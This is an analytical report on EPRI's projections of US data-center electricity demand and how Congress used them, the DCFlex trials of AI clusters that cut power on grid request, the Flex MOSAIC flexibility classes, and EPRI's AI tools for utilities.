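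From the start, public discussion of EPRI's May 2024 forecast tended to focus on the top of its range. Reuters' *Data centers could use 9% of US electricity by 2030* (2024) gave the full range of growth rates in the text but only the highest result in the headline. At a House hearing on AI and electricity, members cited estimates that data centers would soon use 9% to 12% of the country's electricity, according to Latitude Media's *Bad data means bad predictions, experts advise Congress on AI load growth*. The 9% was probably EPRI's, though Latitude Media does not name the source. If so, the lowest estimate the members cited was the top of EPRI's range. Members also cited US load growth of 5% to 20% a year. EPRI now expects 2% to 3.6% for the country as a whole, so some of them may have been quoting growth rates for data centers alone.

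EPRI's executive director for AI and quantum computing also testified at a House Science subcommittee hearing on nuclear power for AI on June 12, 2025 (Renshaw, 2025, *Written Testimony*). Renshaw told members that AI's energy demands were "growing rapidly and unpredictably", as quoted in EPRI's *Nuclear Among Technologies to Help Power AI Data Center's Soaring Energy Demands*.

In April 2026, two months after EPRI's new paper came out, staff who prepared members for a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing still cited the May 2024 paper. The summary of the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) uses Berkeley Lab's estimate of 176 TWh for 2023 instead of EPRI's 152 TWh. Outside Congress, researchers who project US electricity load have added EPRI's 2024 growth scenarios to projections that had missed the data-center boom.

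At the April hearing, both parties called accurate load forecasting essential, according to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *House Energy & Commerce Energy Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). On September 15 the House passed the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act, a bipartisan bill to improve such forecasting, and sent it to the Senate.

### Utility interests, speculative projects and past errors

Many of the utilities that belong to EPRI earn a regulated return on what they build, so a high forecast can help them justify building more. In October 2024, EPRI estimated that new data-center load would raise spending on the power system through 2035 by $90 billion to $254 billion, after tax credits and excluding the cost of connecting data centers to local grids. In the High case of the 2026 study, developers build gas plants at more than twice the recent rate. If the load never arrives, a utility's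 customers may still have to pay for the plants. EPSA, which represents competing power producers whose investors bear such losses themselves, makes this argument in *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026). EPSA also has an interest, because its members would lose business if utilities built more of their own plants.

The best answer to the suspicion that EPRI's projection is biased is to compare it with other forecasts. Berkeley Lab, which doesn't build power plants, has a reference case higher than EPRI's Medium case. BloombergNEF's forecast of 118 GW is near the top of EPRI's range of 56 to 132 GW. EPRI's numbers can therefore be explained without its utility members' interests, though they could still be wrong. If those interests did have an effect, it would most likely be in the choice of completion shares, which are a matter of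 judgment.

Those shares matter because many projects will never open. EPRI warned in October 2024 that projections based on developers' applications to utilities were "likely upper bounds", because duplicate and speculative applications were common. EPSA reports that AEP Ohio had more than 30 GW of prospective data-center load when it asked for firmer financial commitments. About 13 GW went on to engineering studies, and customers signed binding agreements for only 5.6 GW of that. BloombergNEF found that companies with no previous data center had announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects.

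EPRI's discounts allow for much of this. The Low case excludes three-quarters of the projects in advanced planning and all of those in early planning. In Ohio, 43% of the load that reached engineering studies led to signed agreements. If those studies roughly correspond to advanced planning, that share is higher than the 25% assumed in the Low case and well below the 75% in the Medium case. The High case, in which every project in advanced planning opens by 2030, looks very hard to achieve. BloombergNEF finds that developers other than the hyperscalers now take 8.4 years from the start of planning to completion.

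Delays are a weaker objection, because data centers that open late could still be running by 2030. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may be late or never built.

Construction so far also makes the Low case look too low. Installed U.S. data-center capacity grew by 13.1 GW, or 42%, between August 2024 and July 2025, according to the efficiency research group ACEEE. By the end of 2025 it had passed 47 GW, 16% more than BloombergNEF had forecast. EPRI's Low case projects 56 GW in 2030. If EPRI and BloombergNEF count capacity in roughly the same way, the country would pass that level within a year at the recent pace.

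Experience is another reason for caution. A forecast made in 2010 by extending the previous decade's growth in data-center load would have been far too high. More recently, Smith and colleagues report, IDC has cut its estimates of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, though buyers are choosing fewer, more powerful chips and projected revenue has risen. EPRI's Tom Wilson told Marshall that even a much more efficient server would have to spread very quickly to make much difference to power demand through 2028.

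EPRI's decision to raise its range is poor evidence against this history, because the increase came mostly from new announcements and construction, not from measured use. Estimates of actual consumption are a better test. Smith and colleagues estimate that consumption grew 14% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, or 39% over the two years, although the 2025 figure includes some projection. The highest growth rate in EPRI's May 2024 paper would have produced 32% growth over two years, and the highest rate in its October report would have produced 39%.

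## Trials of flexible data centers and of AI tools for utilities

EPRI's 2026 projection leaves out the possibility that data centers will cut their load when the grid is short of power. Including it would hardly change the annual totals, because a data center that cuts back for a few hours a year still uses nearly as much electricity. But it could change how soon a data center gets connected and how many new power plants it needs.

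### Why a few hours a year matter

Utilities build for the highest demand of the year, which usually comes on a few very hot or very cold days. When a developer asks for a connection, the utility checks whether its lines and power plants could serve the new load during peak demand. Planners traditionally assume that the load will be running at full power, according to EPRI Journal's *How a Common Language for Flexibility Can Speed Large Load Interconnection* (2026). If the grid couldn't serve the load, the developer may have to wait for new equipment. EPRI's *DCFlex Data Center Flexible Load Initiative* (2026) puts the wait at seven years or more, while developers want a connection in two years or less.

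Flexible load is load that a customer can reduce, delay or move elsewhere at those times. Suppose a 100 MW data center agrees to drop to 75 MW for up to 200 hours a year. The utility then needs to find only 75 MW for it at the peak, and the data center gives up very little:

25 MW × 200 hours = 5,000 MWh

That is about 0.6% of the 876,000 MWh it would use at full power all year. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 study by Norris and colleagues at Duke University, applied similar reasoning to the whole country and found that existing US grids could take roughly 100 GW of new load if that load could cut its annual use by about 0.5%. This is more than the 90 GW average load of all US data centers in EPRI's High case for 2030.

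EPRI has planned case studies of five power systems, including those of California, Ontario and the Chicago area, because a national total can't show whether the lines to a particular site have spare capacity. In each study, EPRI first assesses whether the region has enough generation, then accounts for the limits of its plants and transmission lines.

### The DCFlex initiative

EPRI launched the Data Center Flexible Load Initiative, or DCFlex, in October 2024 to test flexibility in working data centers. Power Systems Design's *EPRI Launches Initiative to Enhance Data Center Flexibility and Grid Reliability* (2024) lists fifteen founding members, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, several utilities and the grid operators of Texas and the mid-Atlantic region. DCFlex had 49 participants by August 2025, including Microsoft and Oracle, according to EPRI Journal's *Flexible Loads, Resilient Grids*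 (2025). Membership passed 65 in 2026, and EPRI says more than 60 companies pay for the work. EPRI first planned five to ten demonstrations. It now plans at least ten and expects to finish them by mid-2028.

### The Phoenix trial

The first results came from an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes how software from the startup Emerald AI controlled a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips.

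The team sorted the jobs on the cluster into four tiers. Jobs in the strictest tier could not slow down. In the other three, a job's average throughput (the work it completes in a given time) could fall by up to 10%, 25% or 50% over a period of three to six hours. With the AI company Databricks, the team put together four mixes of training, fine-tuning and inference jobs to represent what customers run.

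The software could save power by slowing the chips with a lower power limit, pausing a job after saving its progress, or giving a job fewer chips. The team had measured beforehand how each job responded to these changes, and a simulator used the measurements to choose a combination that would meet the power target without breaking any job's limit.

Two local utilities required the cluster to cut its power by 25% over 15 minutes, hold the cut for three hours, and then restore power without exceeding its earlier level. It did this on May 1 and May 3, during each utility's peak. In a re-enactment of a 2020 emergency in California, it also cut power by 15% and then by a further 10%. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, the software met every power target and every job stayed within its limit.

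The limits were generous, however. In a six-hour experiment, a job in the most flexible tier could stop for all three hours of a power reduction and still comply, since its average throughput would fall by exactly half. Jobs in that tier occupied 44% to 63% of the chips, depending on the mix, so pausing some of them could have saved a quarter of the power. The perfect record is good evidence that the software can schedule jobs accurately, but much weaker evidence that customers would barely notice. The software also left the strictest jobs alone, including answering users in real time, and a cluster running only those jobs could not have reduced its power this way.

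The cut was small in absolute terms, at most about 26 kW. Colangelo and colleagues measured only the chips' power, not the whole building's, and 256 chips rated at 400 watts each draw at most about 102 kW, of which the cut was a quarter. DCFlex had no access to the building's cooling or backup power, according to Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*, and some grid planners wanted more field data on whether a data center could go entirely offline.

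Ten of the fifteen authors worked for Emerald AI, which sells the software. The others worked for EPRI, for Nvidia, which has invested in Emerald AI, and for Salt River Project, one of the two utilities. Emerald AI lists Salt River Project's president among its advisers. The company has a large financial stake in such results. It raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion, according to *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026). The journal *Nature Energy* has since published the trial, which is some reassurance, but a repeat with another company's software would provide more.

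### What the later trials measured

Emerald AI's software also ran the four trials that followed.

| Trial | Date | AI chips | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | May 2025 | 256 | 25% cut for three hours |
| Chicago | September and October 2025 | 80 | Power control with unfamiliar jobs |
| London | December 2025 | 96 | Cuts of up to 40%, some within about a minute |
| Virginia and Chicago | December 2025 | 160 | Up to all of the test load moved between sites |
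| Oregon | By June 2026 | 144 | Response to live utility signals |

The Chicago trial, which EPRI describes as "scaled", used fewer than a third as many chips as the Phoenix trial. But its software had no advance information about the jobs, which made the task harder. EPRI concludes that AI clusters can adjust their power use without harming critical work, though its summary does not give the size of the reductions.

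The trial between Virginia and Chicago involved work that can't wait, such as answering a user's question. That work can move to a data center on a less strained grid if the extra distance doesn't delay the answer too much. EPRI reports that up to 100% of the test load moved from Ashburn to Chicago. On a commercial scale, the owner would need spare chips and power at the second site when the work moves.

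The London trial produced the most detailed results. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, describes a 130 kW cluster that received 22 requests to adjust its power use over five days, some without warning. The cluster met more than 200 power targets. It cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds in one test and by 40% in about a minute in another. The team checked the chips' own readings against meters on the equipment racks, an improvement on the Phoenix trial.

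The report also says that the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance in a ten-hour experiment. This was apparently the experiment in which the cluster cut its power by only 10%, so the figure doesn't show how those jobs performed during the 40% cut. All the jobs the report lists were forms of fine-tuning, which can pause more easily than a service with users waiting. The jobs were realistic, but the cluster was out of production during the tests, according to EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*.

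Some of the report's language overstates what the experiment showed. In one test, the cluster lowered its power as a simulated football audience switched on kettles, which the report describes as "effectively neutralising" the surge on the local substation. The real surge, in 2021, was nearly 1 GW. The cluster's 35% cut was about 45 kW, so offsetting the real surge would take about 22,000 such clusters.

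Other demonstrations address different problems or have not yet produced comparable numbers. Google and the utility Duke Energy planned to work out how Duke could call on Google's data center in Lenoir, North Carolina, to adjust its power use. EPRI's April 2026 presentation lists the site but gives no measured reduction in power use. A project in Paris tests whether a data center can stay connected through a brief fault, because suddenly losing a large load leaves the grid with too much generation. In May 2026, EPRI tested a vegetable-oil fuel in a 2 MW backup generator in Texas, according to EPRI's *DCFlex Demonstrations*.

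EPRI planned to run the most important test in late 2026 at a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, which was still under construction that May. The five completed trials used 736 chips in total, compared with about 25,000 at Manassas. At that size, the software must also coordinate cooling across thousands of chips, which none of the small clusters required.

### Flex MOSAIC, a common description of flexibility

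A utility can plan around flexible load only if it knows what the data center will do. EPRI found that utilities would ask developers what flexibility they could offer, and the developers would reply by asking what the utility needed. In March 2026 it released Flex MOSAIC, a framework with five classes that either side can use to answer. Rahkonen (2026), in *Grid flexibility classification gives structure to demand response*, an analysis for the data-center research firm Uptime Institute, translates the classes into hours:

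| Class | Minimum notice | Length of each cut | Use per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, critical peaking | One day | Up to 5 hours | About 1%, or 88 hours |
| B, peaking | One day | Up to 5 hours | About 5%, or 438 hours |
| C, prolonged | One day | 24 hours or more | Up to 10%, or 876 hours |
| D, fast | 5 minutes | Up to 2 hours | About 8%, or 701 hours |
| E, fully grid responsive | 5 minutes | 24 hours or more | Over 30% |

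Classes C and D each include the duties of A and B, and Class E includes everything.

Rahkonen notes that, according to EPRI's online demonstration tool, a data center that can put off 20% of its computing qualifies for Class A. If this cuts a 100 MW data center's demand by 20 MW, the utility could ask for the cut a day ahead, for up to five hours at a time and about 88 hours a year. The owner would give up around 1,760 MWh, or 0.2% of a year's use at full power. Backup generators or batteries able to supply the same 20% would also qualify.

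Higher classes need different equipment. Data centers in Class B would run backup generators for about 438 hours a year, more than many environmental permits allow, and generators clean enough to be permitted for that many hours cost 25% to 50% more. Today's batteries generally can't last through a Class C event but can handle the brief cuts in Class D. For Class E, Rahkonen expects data centers to need their own primary power plant, such as gas turbines.

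The trials cover only part of this range. The cuts in the Phoenix trial were as long as those in Class A, and the London site responded faster than Class D requires. The longest cut in London lasted a little over ten hours, compared with 24 hours in Class C, and no trial has tested a full year of requests.

The framework is also incomplete. It gives little guidance so far on how large a cut in power use must be, which planners need to know as much as how long the cut must last. EPRI expected to publish a final version by October 2026, but in November its *Inside Flex MOSAIC* still listed the tool for evaluating a site as "coming soon". More than 50 organizations, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, have signed EPRI's *An Open Letter to the Power and Digital Infrastructure Industries* in support of the framework. Their signatures commit them to little, because the letter describes the framework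 as non-binding.

### How much flexibility will owners offer?

The trials showed that software can cut the power used by AI computing quickly and accurately, at least on small clusters with enough work that can wait. The trials could not establish how much flexibility owners will offer commercially, because the partners had agreed to take part and had chosen the jobs.

Data-center owners have a good economic reason to offer some flexibility. An owner who cuts a quarter of the load for 200 hours a year loses the equivalent of 50 hours at full power. Connecting one month sooner gains about 730 hours, enough to make up for more than fourteen years of such cuts. Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia are promoting this exchange of flexibility for earlier connection through an alliance they formed in September 2026. Parker (2026) announced the alliance in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance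 to Advance Flexible AI Data Centers*.

The case for flexibility is weaker when a data center is already connected to the grid or its owner doesn't control the computers. Companies that rent space to others would have to write power cuts into their tenants' contracts. Rahkonen finds that most operators still prefer a firm supply from the first day. Mytton, who criticized OpenAI's lack of detail about ChatGPT's energy use, once called academic work on data-center flexibility "completely disconnected from commercial realities". Sharma Frank, an adviser to Emerald AI, accepts that this was a fair description of the industry at the time.

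Grid operators may also want more flexibility than the trials tested. Under a "non-firm" connection in Britain, the operator can cut a customer's entire demand during faults or heavy loading, typically without payment. A data center owner willing to cut demand by 25% for three hours might well refuse those terms.

Cooling probably can't close the gap. EPRI says it makes up 30% to 40% of a data center's load and considers it underused as a source of flexibility. Rahkonen objects that cooling systems run close to their limit in hot weather, when the grid is under the most strain, and that turning them down can slow or stop the computers within minutes. EPRI estimates that chilling a building in advance and similar measures can provide "tens of minutes or more" of flexibility, but a Class A event can last five hours.

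Many owners may therefore choose to run generators instead of slowing their chips. Rahkonen thinks standby generation is likely to be the best approach for large data centers. The data centers would still draw less power from the grid, but part of the saving in new power plants would come from moving generation to the customer's site, which adds fuel costs and emissions there.

Commitments are better evidence than trials, and a few exist. Google said in March 2026 that it had put 1 GW of flexible demand into contracts with US utilities, but it has not disclosed how long the cuts in demand would last or whether they are mandatory. Texas law requires loads of 75 MW or more to take part in programs for reducing demand, so owners' willingness matters much less there.

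### AI tools for the power industry

EPRI also works on AI for utilities. In March 2025 it launched the Open Power AI Consortium, which aims to build open models trained on the industry's own data. General-purpose models are trained mostly on public text, but much of the information utility engineers need is in technical reports, equipment records and operating procedures that are not public.

The industry's need for its own models depends partly on how well public models already perform. In December 2025, EPRI published what it described as the electric sector's first benchmark results for public language models. The models did better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. The open-ended results matter more to a utility because an engineer diagnosing a failing transformer isn't given a set of possible answers. Even those results measure knowledge rather than usefulness on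 the job, and they are dated because developers have released much stronger models since 2025. EPRI's work on AI tools also includes a risk framework called SAFERai.
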